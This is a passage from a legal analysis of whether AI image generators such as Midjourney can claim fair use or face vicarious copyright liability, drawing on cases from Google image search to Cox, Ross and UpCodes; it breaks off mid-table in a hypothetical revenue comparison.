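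Midjourney has a better argument based on its users' purposes. Someone may ask for Darth Vader to mock the films or comment on politics, and a parody can be fair use. Under *Warhol* a court would have to look at each use, so the same Vader might be fair in a satirical blog post and infringing on a T-shirt. The argument therefore depends on who makes the copy, which is disputed. If the subscriber makes it, the subscriber's purpose matters, and some subscribers will have purposes that favor fair use. If Midjourney makes it, the relevant purpose is Midjourney's, which is to supply the requested picture, whatever the subscriber plans to do with it.

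Even on the second view, Midjourney might argue that it supplies new expression, since no film contains Vader on that beach. That argument had a reasonable chance before the 2023 Warhol ruling, but a court would now point out that Warhol's portrait also had a new look. Sag read the ruling the same way in the 2023 testimony, and thought that a model that merely passed on existing expression to a new audience would be a very poor candidate for fair use. The Copyright Act also reserves to the owner the right to adapt a character to new scenes.

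### How much a generator needs to copy

Under the third fair use factor, which concerns the amount copied, Arriba and Google could copy whole photographs because users had to recognise them in search results. No one needs to recognise the copies used to train a generator, so its operator needs another justification for copying whole images.

OpenAI argues that taking whole books was reasonable because a language model needs hundreds of billions of words or more to learn general patterns. Alsup agreed in *Bartz*, writing that since Anthropic reasonably needed so many works, using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next". Image generators have a further reason to use whole works. A model could learn the texture of feathers from a corner of a photograph, but it needs complete pictures to learn where photographers usually place a heron in the frame. Framing is part of what copyright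 protects in a single photograph, although anyone may use the framing habits that photographers share.

The comparison with search shows a weakness in the argument from scale. Google has to copy the heron photograph to make it findable. A generator needs many pictures but hardly ever a particular one, so the photographer can fairly say that the model would have been just as good without hers. But if every owner could exclude a work on that ground, there would be no model. Alsup dealt with this by judging the works together. A judge who reads "reasonably necessary" one work at a time could reach the opposite conclusion. CommonCanvas, a model trained on openly licensed pictures, would support the photographer, because it shows that a developer can build a generator without her permission or her picture. It does not show that such a model would satisfy Midjourney's customers.

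An operator that wants its model to draw a character such as Batman on request does need pictures of him, but it copies them for a purpose that Warner Bros. already serves. Copying the same pictures only to train a detector that blocks images of Batman might be easier to justify, because that use is close to plagiarism detection and nobody would see the copies.

In *Authors Guild*, the judges gave less weight to how much Google had copied than to how much it had made available to the public. Google kept complete scans but showed only snippets, and even determined searchers could assemble no more than 16% of a book from them. OpenAI relies on this distinction. The plaintiffs' expert prompted its models more than 5.3 million times, and the longest passage he obtained was 1,899 words, or 0.6% of *A Game of Thrones*.

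Midjourney would struggle to offer a figure like that, because pictures are not shown in snippets. A thumbnail shows the whole photograph, but its low resolution made it safe. An output that copies the heron photograph closely shows nearly all of it at a useful size, and an output that contains Batman shows his whole costume. An operator cannot limit such an output to 0.6% of the original. It can only make these pictures rarer by filtering prompts and outputs, and tests of existing filters suggest that this works unevenly.

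## How charging for the service affects fair use

Whether customers got a substitute for the original is a better guide to fair use rulings than whether they paid. Companies that charge have won fair use cases, and a non-profit that gave everything away has lost one. Unlike Google's image search, Midjourney charges its users, which may count against it because the first fair use factor includes whether a use is commercial.

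### What "commercial" means

The Supreme Court's usual definition of commercial use comes from *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). Harper & Row was about to publish former President Gerald Ford's memoirs, and *Time* magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print an excerpt first. *The Nation*, another magazine, obtained the manuscript and printed the most newsworthy passages before *Time* could. *Time* cancelled its article and refused to pay the remaining $12,500. *The Nation* argued that it had been reporting news. The Court said the question was whether the magazine stood to profit from the work "without paying the customary price", not whether money was its only motive.

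This definition is easier to apply to some pictures than others. Companies pay for a licence to print Darth Vader on posters and lunchboxes, so a company that sells pictures of him without a licence has avoided a customary price. A magazine would also pay the photographer to print her heron picture. But until a few years ago hardly anyone paid to train a model on a heron photograph, so it is harder to say what price Midjourney avoided by training on hers.

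In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew had sold nearly 250,000 copies of a parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher refused a licence. An appeals court presumed the parody unfair because it was sold for profit. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption and held that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial character matters. Judge Ikuta later applied this rule to Google.

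*American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (Restrepo, 2026), a Third Circuit opinion on building standards, quotes the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Google v. Oracle* that a finding that copying was not commercial helps the defendant, but a finding that it was commercial does not necessarily hurt. A company that charges therefore loses a possible advantage but does not necessarily lose the factor.

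### Paid search services that lost

Some search services do charge, and they show what happens when the function stays close to Google's and the revenue changes.

Meltwater sold businesses subscriptions to a service that tracked news about them. Its software crawled news sites and sent subscribers reports listing each article that matched their keywords, with the headline, the opening words, the sentence around the keyword and a link. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, sued over 33 articles. Meltwater argued that it was a search engine and cited *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*. Judge Denise Cote of the federal court in Manhattan ruled against it in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013).

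Cote described Meltwater as an expensive subscription service that marketed itself as a news-clipping business, unlike a search tool open to the public. But she also had evidence that its reports replaced the articles. By AP's calculation, Meltwater subscribers clicked through to AP's stories about 0.08% of the time, compared with 56% for Google News users. The real gap was probably smaller, because the first figure seems to count excerpts and the second users. Some of Meltwater's competitors also paid AP to license the content that Meltwater took without paying. If Meltwater had been free but had the same click-through rate, its fair use defense would have been almost as weak, because AP's paying licensees would have had to compete with a service that charged nothing.

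*Fox News Network v. TVEyes* (2018) comes closer to a controlled experiment. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made a searchable text of what people said on them. For $500 a month, subscribers could search for a word, find the broadcasts that used it, and watch, save, download and email clips of up to ten minutes. The same fee covered both the text search, which Fox did not challenge in the Second Circuit, and the clips, which the court held were not fair use.

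The appeals judges thought the clips somewhat transformative, because they let people go straight to the material they wanted, and found that the first fair use factor slightly favoured TVEyes despite the $500 fee. TVEyes lost because it gave customers nearly everything in Fox's programmes that they wanted to see, and because of its effect on the market. The trial judge had found little sign that subscribers used the service instead of watching Fox. They had played only 560 clips from the 19 programmes in the lawsuit, for an average of less than a minute. The appeals judges looked instead at the market for selling clips to businesses that want to monitor the news. The fee counted against TVEyes in that market, because the service's success showed that such customers would pay well and that Fox could have collected some of the money.

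The third case involved Ross Intelligence, which ran an AI search engine for lawyers. It answered plain-language questions with passages from about ten million public-domain judicial opinions. To teach the software which passages answered which questions, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Many of the questions in the memos came from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for Westlaw, its legal research service.

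In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the District of Delaware trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused in 2023 to decide the case without a jury. In 2025 he wrote that his earlier decision "had not gone far enough", and he held that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. The Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at prices "in line with" Westlaw's, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched. *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, reports that Ross conceded at the hearing that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user.

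Ross's prices mattered because they showed that it wanted Westlaw's customers. If Ross had offered its service for free, it would have had a somewhat better argument on the first fair use factor, but law firms would have had even more reason to leave Westlaw.

Ross's customers saw only public court opinions, never the headnotes, but Ross still lost because it had used the headnotes to build a rival product. An image generator's operator therefore cannot assume that training is excused because its outputs don't copy anyone's work. How far this reasoning extends is disputed. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect someone to test the reasoning in such cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI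 Defendants Worried*, takes the copyright owners' side. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, had described Ross's product as a "decidedly niche application".

Unlike Ross's software, a generator produces new expression. This may make its training more transformative, which favours fair use, but it also lets the generator compete with far more people, which weighs against fair use. The Third Circuit's rulings do not bind the California court hearing the studios' case.

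### A paid service that won, and free ones

iParadigms ran Turnitin, a service that schools paid to check essays for plagiarism. It kept a full copy of each essay so that it could compare later ones with it. Four high school students sued, and in *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, held that the archive was fair use.

The judges accepted that Turnitin, iParadigms' plagiarism checker, was a commercial product. But iParadigms used the essays only for comparison, not for what they expressed, and nobody would read its archive instead of buying an essay. The students argued that Turnitin could spoil sales of their work to people who wanted to hand it in as their own. The judges replied that Turnitin did not substitute for the essays. A use that reduces demand without supplying a replacement, as a harsh review does, causes no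 harm that copyright law recognises.

Among paid services, Turnitin is the most useful precedent for Midjourney's training. It copied whole works without permission, kept them, charged for its service and won its fair use case. A photographer could respond that Midjourney, unlike Turnitin, produces the same kind of work that it copies.

UpCodes, the company in Restrepo's case, put building codes online, including ten technical standards owned by ASTM, a non-profit organisation. Anyone with a free account could read them, and a paid subscription added bookmarks, annotation, automation and AI tools. In April 2026, the Third Circuit held that UpCodes' fair use defence was likely to succeed, mainly because UpCodes published the standards as law, while ASTM published them as current best practice.

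Restrepo's discussion of commercial use is the most detailed in any of these cases. The trial judge had called the use "largely noncommercial". Restrepo considered it more commercial than that, because UpCodes was a for-profit company and the free standards probably brought visitors to its site, some of whom might later pay. But subscribers paid for the company's own tools, not for ASTM's standards, and indirect benefits weigh less than direct profit, so the issue ended up helping neither side much.

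On the fourth factor, Restrepo agreed that people who can read a standard for free have less reason to buy it, and called this exactly the kind of loss that the factor covers. UpCodes avoided losing on this factor because the evidence had gaps. A modest number of its users were known ASTM subscribers, or shared an email domain with one, but nothing showed how many had cancelled. Nine of the ten standards were also out of date, and sales of a standard fell sharply once a newer version appeared. This reasoning was fairly generous to UpCodes, which had the burden of proving fair use.

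The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, lost its fair use defense even though it didn't charge for its service. It lent digital copies of publishers' books for free and promoted itself as a free alternative to buying them. In 2024, the Second Circuit declined to call this commercial because the link between the copying and any profit was too weak. It still ruled against the Archive because the copies served the same purpose as the originals and could replace them.

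| Service | What users paid | Could it replace what the owner sold? | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltwater | Subscription | Yes, for AP's licensed clipping services | No |
| TVEyes clips | $500 a month | Yes, for licensed clips | No |
| Ross | Prices "in line with" Westlaw's | Yes, some firms switched | No |
| Turnitin | Fee paid by schools | No | Yes |
| UpCodes | Nothing; extra tools cost money | Partly; no proof of cancelled subscriptions | Probably |
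| Internet Archive | Nothing | Yes, for books | No |

The six cases suggest that charging a fee has little effect by itself on whether a use is fair. Some paid services won and others lost, and the same was true of free services, but every service that clearly replaced what the owner sold lost. Because a service's purpose was closely tied to whether it replaced the owner's product, six cases are too few to separate the effects of those two factors very well.

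If Midjourney's subscribers buy processor time, as its price list suggests, the company can argue that they are paying for its technology, as UpCodes' customers were. The comparison works reasonably well for a picture of an ordinary heron but badly for one of Darth Vader, because UpCodes gave everyone the copied text and charged for something else, while a Midjourney subscriber pays and receives a picture of Vader. Restrepo distinguished UpCodes from Video Pipeline on this ground, since Video Pipeline charged a fee to stream its previews of Disney's films.

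### Generators that are free or carry advertising

Several large generators, including Grok on X, now earn money from advertising, much as search engines do. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on its free plan and its $8 Go plan. Meta's free assistant makes pictures, and since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with it to help choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram.

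The operator of an image generator that switched from subscriptions to advertising could argue that it no longer sells pictures. This would probably help it a little under the first fair use factor, as it helped Arriba and Google that their income was only loosely tied to the images they copied.

Copyhype's *Should fair use give an advantage to certain business models?* criticizes the UpCodes ruling and argues that free access is usually part of a commercial strategy. Companies that offer free services collect attention, data and market share, and make money from them. Copyhype would ask whether the company used copyrighted expression as an input to a profit-seeking business, regardless of what users paid. On that test, an advertising-funded image generator is as commercial as a paid one like Midjourney. Google's image search is too, though Google might still win on the purpose of its use.

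Judge Vince Chhabria took a similar view of free software in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a case that 13 authors brought over language models. He treated the training as commercial even though Meta lets people download its Llama models for free, because Meta expected generative AI to earn it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

Under the fourth factor, free access is more likely to hurt the market for the copyrighted work. Few parents would take out a $10 subscription to avoid buying one Darth Vader birthday card, but many would ask an assistant they already have, so a free generator replaces more small purchases. A subscription service is more likely to attract heavy users, such as someone who prints T-shirts to sell, and each of them may do more damage.

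Charging a fee also affects what a copyright owner can prove. A studio suing Midjourney can point to about $200 million of revenue in 2023 and argue, as the judges did in TVEyes, that customers pay well for this kind of service. That argument is incomplete, because most subscribers may have paid for pictures that have nothing to do with the studio. A studio suing a free generator has no subscription revenue to point to and would have to show lost sales or licences in some other way, although the losses might be larger.

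Midjourney would do little for its fair use defense by making its image generator free, like Google's image search. If its outputs replace licensed pictures, offering them for free makes the replacement easier. Otherwise, charging a subscription does the defense little harm.

### Lost sales and lost licences

Unlike a blurred thumbnail, an output that copies a particular picture or character can replace a sale. A studio would most likely lose sales of posters, cards, clothing and other merchandise, since few people will cancel a film subscription because they can generate pictures of Batman.

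Tushnet, in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, reports the court's estimate that the case involves "tens of millions of subscriber prompts" associated with the studios' works. The two sides are working out how to sample these prompts statistically, which would provide the figure on ordinary use that tests of generators could not. But prompts can't be counted as lost sales, because some probably produced nothing recognisable, and many people who made a Batman picture for fun would never have bought one.

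Lost licence fees are harder to assess. Almost any unauthorised use deprives the owner of a fee the user might have paid, so if every lost fee counted as harm, no defendant could ever win the market-harm factor. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an oil company's researchers had photocopied journal articles. The Second Circuit avoided the circularity by counting lost licence fees only for markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

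Judges disagree about whether copyright owners are entitled to the market for licensing training data. Chhabria held that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* were not entitled to a fee for training, because that argument was circular. Alsup reached the same result in *Bartz*. Bibas went the other way in the Ross case and counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit wrote that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on the headnotes, and the judges did not think the lack of licences to outsiders disproved the market.

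Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reads the Thomson Reuters ruling too broadly, because the defendant had also set out to replace Westlaw. A copyright owner who complained only of an unpaid training fee would have a weaker case than Thomson Reuters did.

Licensing deals for pictures fall into different groups, and each is evidence of a different market:

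- **Training.** Shutterstock, a stock library, has supplied pictures to OpenAI since 2021 and reported $104 million of revenue from AI licensing in 2023. Lionsgate, a film studio, agreed in 2024 to let Runway train a custom model on its library.
- **Characters in outputs.** In December 2025 Disney agreed to let OpenAI's users generate more than 200 of its characters, and to invest $1 billion in the company. The arrangement collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, the video generator at the centre of the deal.
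- **Display.** Getty Images, another stock library, agreed in October 2025 to supply pictures to Perplexity, an AI search company, which shows them in its answers.

In its October 2026 brief, the Copyright Alliance cites the Getty agreement to argue that robust licensing markets for AI training exist. But that agreement covers displaying pictures, and most of the other deals listed in the brief involve music or text. The Shutterstock sales are better evidence for a photographer because they show AI companies paying for ordinary pictures in bulk, though they don't show that one heron photograph is worth more than a few cents in such a sale.

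The Disney deal is stronger evidence for the studios' claims about outputs, because it shows that a large AI company valued permission to generate these characters. Midjourney can reply that the deal collapsed, and that it combined a licence with an investment and so doesn't establish a customary price. A court would probably still find that this market is likely to develop, since Disney has licensed its characters for other uses for decades.

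Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in *Bartz*, which received final approval in July 2026, concerned pirated copies. Alsup had already held that the training was fair use. People will be tempted to use the settlement as a price, and Mills calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. A company that collected its pictures from public websites would reasonably object to that comparison.

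### Market dilution

Even if no output resembles the photographer's heron and she had no prospect of selling a training licence, she might still lose income, because a magazine that once bought heron photographs can now generate one for about five cents. Chhabria argued in *Kadrey* that this kind of loss can count against fair use under the fourth factor. Under his theory, usually called market dilution, a model trained on copyrighted works can flood the market with competing works, so that people buy fewer of the originals even though none of the new works copies them.

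Chhabria acknowledged that this was unlike earlier fair use cases, and thought the difference came from the technology. A person who studies novels may write a few competing ones, while someone using a model can produce millions of texts with very little effort. He expected the theory to defeat fair use in many cases. It failed in *Kadrey* because the authors suing Meta had barely argued it and offered no real evidence, while Meta had evidence that Llama had not reduced their sales. He ruled for Meta but said the ruling did not establish that its training was lawful.

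He also expected the harm to vary, because readers who want a particular famous novelist are less likely to accept a machine's substitute than readers who want any romance or spy story. The theory is therefore more useful to the heron photographer than to Disney, since a buyer who needs a picture of a heron will often accept any good one, but a child who wants Darth Vader won't accept an unknown villain in a black helmet. Disney also has little need of the theory because it can show outputs that contain its characters.

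Image search offers nothing comparable. Google's results added no new pictures to the market, and could even bring the photographer a buyer.

Alsup had rejected the same dilution argument two days earlier in *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright protects authors from copying but not from competition. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a teacher cannot produce competitors on anything like the scale of generative AI. The Copyright Office endorsed a version of the dilution argument in its 2025 report, while admitting that it was in uncharted territory. The Justice Department criticized the Office's reasoning in September 2026.

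The UpCodes opinion partly supports the critics. Restrepo wrote that the relevant loss comes from substitution, and quoted the Second Circuit's remark that courts ask whether the copy "usurps the market", not whether it damages the market. Chhabria would say that dilution is indirect substitution. Authors Alliance (2025) also favoured a narrow reading of the fourth factor in a brief in the Ross appeal.

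Causation is probably the harder problem in practice. Even if stock photographers can prove that their sales fell by a third after generators became popular, they must still connect the fall to the copying of their pictures. An operator will argue that a model trained only on licensed and openly available photographs would have taken the same customers, a claim that CommonCanvas makes at least testable. If the claim is true, the photographers lost income to the technology rather than to infringement. If models trained without their work are noticeably worse and customers avoid them, the photographers have a much better case. A fair comparison would need sales data from the photographers and usage data from the operators, which nobody seems to have combined for pictures.

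The subscription hardly enters into dilution, except that cheaper pictures flood a market faster. A free generator would be the worst offender.

### What Midjourney may learn about the studios' own AI

Market harm was also at issue in part of a dispute over evidence in the studios' case. Midjourney asked for documents about how the studios develop and use AI tools for pictures and video. It also asked for every prompt the studios or their agents had tried while preparing the complaints, including those that produced nothing useful. On 15 June 2026 the court granted part of the first request and refused the second.

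Midjourney mainly argued that its use was transformative because studios that build the same kind of model have conceded that such models make something new. The court rejected this because the first factor concerns what the defendant did with the claimant's works, not what the claimant does in its own business. Tushnet doubted the court's reasoning, since the studios' purpose would be the same as Midjourney's and only the user would differ.

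Midjourney also relied on industry custom. The Ninth Circuit once wrote that fair use is appropriate where a reasonable owner would have consented, and Midjourney argued that studios that scrape pictures themselves can hardly call scraping unreasonable. The court accepted that custom may be relevant, but noted that courts consistently reject "everybody else is doing it" as a defence. It also found little merit in Midjourney's claim that the studios had "unclean hands". That defence, which rarely succeeds, applies when the claimant has seriously wronged the defendant in the same matter.

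The court required the studios to produce documents sufficient to show any generative AI that they have developed, trained or considered for making consumer pictures or video with the characters in the lawsuit, including the training data. They must also show any cases in which they approved such uses by employees and contractors. They need not produce documents about tools meant only for internal work.

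These documents could easily hurt Midjourney. If Disney has planned a service that lets fans generate its characters, Midjourney is occupying a market that Disney was about to enter. In the same way, Thomson Reuters's use of headnotes in its own AI products helped it show that the market for them was real. But documents showing that the studios had considered the idea and dropped it would make the lost market look more speculative.

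The court held that the unused prompts would reveal the lawyers' thinking, which the rules protect almost completely. It added that their number was "infinitesimal" compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts. Tushnet worried that the ruling makes it harder to find out how much effort it takes to get an infringing output. The worry is reasonable in general, but Midjourney runs the service and can search its own records for the studios' accounts.

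On 29 June Midjourney asked for a review of the order. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports the company's claim that the studios had downloaded and copied millions of images without licences, and that this would be powerful evidence of what the industry considers fair. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has called Midjourney's efforts a "fishing expedition". Even if Midjourney wins the review, documents about internal tools would help its argument about industry custom more than its argument about the market, because a tool that customers never use is weak evidence of what they would have paid for.

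## When revenue makes a provider answerable for its users

If a court decides that subscribers make the infringing pictures, Midjourney isn't directly liable for those outputs, but it may still be vicariously liable. A provider is vicariously liable if it profits directly from someone else's infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. It doesn't need to know about the infringement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. Midjourney could therefore be liable for a subscriber's copy of a heron photograph that nobody at the company had seen.

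The owner must first identify a direct infringer other than the provider. Perfect 10 argued that Google's users infringed when their browsers automatically saved full-size pictures. Ikuta held that this saving was probably fair use, which left the websites that had republished the pictures as the only undisputed direct infringers. For a generator, the possible direct infringers are its subscribers, and some will have a fair use defence. If a subscriber makes fair use of Darth Vader to mock a politician, Midjourney can't be vicariously liable for the picture, because nobody has infringed. The studios would have a stronger claim over a subscriber who printed Vader on T-shirts and sold them.

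### Why Google could not control other websites

Control means both the legal right and the practical ability to stop the infringement. Perfect 10 was unlikely to prove that Google had either.

To show that Google had the legal right to stop infringement, Perfect 10 relied on Google's AdSense agreement, which allowed Google to end its partnership with a website that violated copyrights. Ikuta answered that a website could keep copying after it lost its advertisements. She contrasted Google with the operator of a swap meet (a flea market) whose contracts allowed it to stop vendors from selling counterfeit recordings on its premises.

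She also contrasted Google with Napster, which the Ninth Circuit had found probably liable in 2001. Napster's users kept music files on their own computers and used its software to find and copy each other's files. They had to register, and Napster could stop a user from copying this way by closing the account. Google had no such power over the websites in its index.

Napster's system couldn't read the music itself, but it had an index of file names. Although users misspelled some of them, the names had to roughly match the music for people to find songs. The judges therefore expected Napster to police its index as fully as it could, but not to examine the music.

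Judge Matz had found that Google's software lacked the practical ability to analyse every image on the internet, compare each with all the world's copyrighted images, and decide which infringed. He also thought Perfect 10's suggestions for blocking infringing sites were imprecise and would block too much. Ikuta accepted these findings and wrote that Google could not police other websites without image-recognition technology.

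That last sentence is no longer true of Google, which now uses computer vision to index pictures. The rest of Matz's finding holds up better. Software can compare a picture with a set that an owner supplies, but nobody has a complete set of the world's copyrighted pictures. Software also cannot tell from a picture whether the website showing it has a licence or a fair use defence. A judge today would probably find that Google could locate many copies of Perfect 10's photographs if Perfect 10 supplied the originals, but that it would sometimes be wrong about which copies were unlawful.

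Google would probably still win, because better software would not give it a legal right to stop another company's website from copying. It could drop the site from its index, but Ikuta treated failing to do so as a question of contributory infringement. In her account, contributory liability concerns a company's failure to stop its own acts that help infringers, while vicarious liability concerns its failure to make the infringers stop.

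### A generator's control over its subscribers

Midjourney is much more like Napster than Google. Its subscribers need accounts, and the software runs only on its computers. It can close an account, as it did with Reid Southen's after he published his tests. Midjourney points out in its defence that its terms of service forbid infringement, but those terms also help the studios because they give Midjourney a legal right to act against subscribers who infringe.

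A provider's practical ability to prevent infringement is more debatable. Creative Commons' *Style, Copyright, and Generative AI Part 2* (March 2023) argued that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion have no practical way to do so, because users can get protected material with generic words, and banning artists' names or other such prompts would also stop parodists and others with lawful purposes. Creative Commons compared the generators to Visa, which the Ninth Circuit had refused to hold vicariously liable for infringement by websites whose card payments it processed.

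The Visa comparison is weak because a website can keep copying pictures after it loses its card payments, but a Midjourney subscriber can't generate anything without Midjourney. The difficulty of telling lawful from unlawful requests is a better argument against liability, since it was one of Matz's reasons for ruling in Google's favour.

Still, a generator's operator has more ways to detect and stop infringement than Google had in 2007. Prompts are rather like Napster's file names, since they must describe the picture at least roughly for the service to be useful. The operator can also inspect each image before delivering it, and Midjourney displays many of them on its Explore page. Some rivals already refuse many requests. In tests by Hoag and colleagues, Amazon's strictest model refused half of the prompts. The studios allege that Midjourney already blocks violent and nude images.

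These filters are unreliable, as Napster's index was. A court that followed the Napster ruling would probably hold Midjourney responsible for infringement that it could reasonably have detected but let through. A prompt that names Batman is easy to detect. The generic prompts that worried Creative Commons are harder to detect, but a court is also most likely to treat Midjourney as the direct infringer in those cases, so the studios would have less need to prove control.

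Ikuta's distinction between contributory and vicarious liability is also hard to apply to a generator. A website stays online after Google drops it, but when Midjourney refuses a prompt, it both changes its own operations and prevents the subscriber's copy.

The position is different if people download a model and run it at home. Stability AI can't close the account of someone who does this with Stable Diffusion, because she doesn't need one. A company that sells access to another company's model falls between a provider that hosts its own model and one that lets people download it. Livewire was in a similar position, selling access to Giganews's servers and owning none. In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Giganews, Inc.* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that Perfect 10 had not adequately alleged that Livewire controlled what its customers did. A reseller of image generation could try the same argument,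 but it would have trouble if it ran its own accounts and could refuse prompts.

### From the dance hall to the flat fee

Courts still explain the financial benefit with an old comparison between a landlord and the owner of a dance hall. A landlord who charges a fixed rent and doesn't supervise the tenant is not liable if the tenant uses the house to infringe copyright. The owner of a dance hall can be liable when a band plays songs there without permission, because the music brings in paying customers.

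The Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024) traces how courts broadened the kinds of revenue that can make a business liable for others' infringement. In 1963 a department store was liable because it took a percentage of every record sold by a business inside its stores, including bootlegs. A swap meet operator took no commission, but it earned admission, parking and refreshment money from people who came to buy counterfeit recordings. That was enough to state a claim because the recordings were a "draw" for customers. Napster's future revenue depended on attracting more users, and more pirated music attracted them.

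The Ninth Circuit held in *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004) that a draw requires a causal link between the infringement and some financial benefit, however small. Someone had scanned stories by the science fiction writer Harlan Ellison and posted them to a Usenet group that America Online (AOL) made available to its subscribers. The trial judge thought Usenet was too small a part of AOL's business to matter. The appeals court disagreed because that reasoning would protect large companies merely for their size.

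Ellison couldn't prove that link. He showed that AOL's business depended on subscribers and that many of them had asked about its decision to block the group, but he had no evidence that anyone had joined because of the infringing material or left when it disappeared. The judges distinguished a draw from "just an added benefit", which customers like but don't pay for the service to get. They also quoted a 1998 Senate report, which said that a flat periodic fee ordinarily isn't a direct financial benefit from infringement, but may be one where the service's value lies in access to infringing material.

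Thirteen years later, the Giganews judges added that the owner's own works must be what draws customers. Perfect 10 had evidence that some people subscribed to Giganews for infringing material in general, but none that anyone subscribed for Perfect 10's pictures. The judges thought a looser rule would let one owner win because of infringements against other owners who were not in court, and that this might conflict with the constitutional limits on who can sue.

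The California court hearing the studios' case has to follow the Ninth Circuit, which requires a direct benefit for vicarious liability. Congress may have intended a looser test. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, quotes a 1976 House of Representatives report on vicarious liability for public performances, under which an indirect benefit from the performance was enough if the defendant hoped to make money from the business.

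### Thirteen per cent of the traffic

The Fourth Circuit plaintiffs had the best evidence of any of these copyright owners, but they still lost on this point. Cox sold internet access to about six million homes and businesses. Record companies and music publishers hired a firm to detect people sharing their songs, and it sent Cox 163,148 notices about subscribers in 2013 and 2014. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for breaking its rules and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. An employee wrote that one repeat infringer should get another chance because he paid $317.63 a month.

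A jury found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement. The Fourth Circuit reversed the vicarious verdict because subscribers paid a flat fee, so Cox would have earned the same if they had all stopped infringing. Keeping an infringer's monthly fee showed only that Cox profited from selling internet access.

The music companies also argued that the ability to infringe attracted customers. About 13% of the traffic on Cox's network came from file-sharing between users, and more than 99% of that sharing was infringing. The judges replied that people need the internet for countless reasons. They found no evidence that anyone had bought access to infringe, or had chosen Cox over a competitor because it was lenient about infringement.

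Cox charged more for faster service, and subscribers with 20 or more notices paid more on average than those with one or two. That didn't persuade the judges either. Those households might have chosen faster plans because they streamed films or had many people online, and the plaintiffs' own expert did not claim to know why anyone chose one.

The Supreme Court refused the music companies' request to review this ruling on vicarious liability, and its March 2026 decision in Cox's favour concerned only contributory infringement. The test of control and direct financial benefit therefore remains in force. Ochoa thinks the decision may still help defendants accused of vicarious infringement, and they can cite the majority's reluctance to expand secondary liability.

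The law professor Justin Hughes sees more risk for companies that host protected material. He told Bloomberg Government (*Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, 2026) that it could be easier to show that infringing works benefit such a site by drawing users and keeping their attention. That is plausible, but not all the early rulings favor owners. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarizes a 2026 ruling in a suit that publishers of songs recorded by Eminem brought against Meta over music on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge accepted that Meta plausibly had the power to stop users from infringing, but dismissed the vicarious claim because the publishers had not connected Meta's advertising and subscription revenue to their songs.

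### What would draw someone to Midjourney

Creative Commons argued that Midjourney earns the same from its users no matter what they generate, and Cox later won with the same reasoning. Creative Commons added that Midjourney did not advertise itself as a tool for infringement. If the studios have no other evidence of benefit, they will probably lose on this element.

The studios suing Midjourney may well find better evidence than the music companies suing Cox did. An internet connection is close to a necessity, while people subscribe to Midjourney only to make pictures and videos, so a subscription has fewer innocent explanations. Midjourney also keeps records of what subscribers asked for. If someone used up the Basic plan's fast hours generating Batman and upgraded the same evening, the studios would have evidence of why that person upgraded, which the music companies never had for Cox's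 subscribers.

Image generators differ a great deal in how readily they draw protected characters, and Midjourney was the most permissive of those Tom's Hardware tested in January 2024. Some users may have chosen it for that reason. The studios would still need evidence of this from surveys, complaints, or cancellations after a filter took effect. Midjourney could strengthen its defense by filtering the studios' characters and showing that subscribers stayed, but a large loss of subscribers would support the studios' case.

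The financial-benefit test favours owners of famous works. Somebody has quite likely subscribed to Midjourney to make pictures of Darth Vader or Batman, but it is very unlikely that anyone subscribed because it might copy one photographer's picture of a heron. The photographer can't rely on subscriptions drawn by Vader, because the Giganews ruling requires the financial benefit to come from infringement of the plaintiff's own work.

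### The same pictures under three ways of charging

Suppose a generator has a million users who make 100 million images a month, and 50,000 of those users make a million images that infringe one studio's characters. Suppose also that the service earns $10 million a month in each of three versions of its business. These numbers are invented, and the advertising rate is probably higher than a real service would earn.

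| How the service earns $10 million a month | Revenue that came with the infringing images | What the studio must prove about benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising at 10 cents per image | $100,000 | Its characters brought users, or extra use, that earned advertising money |
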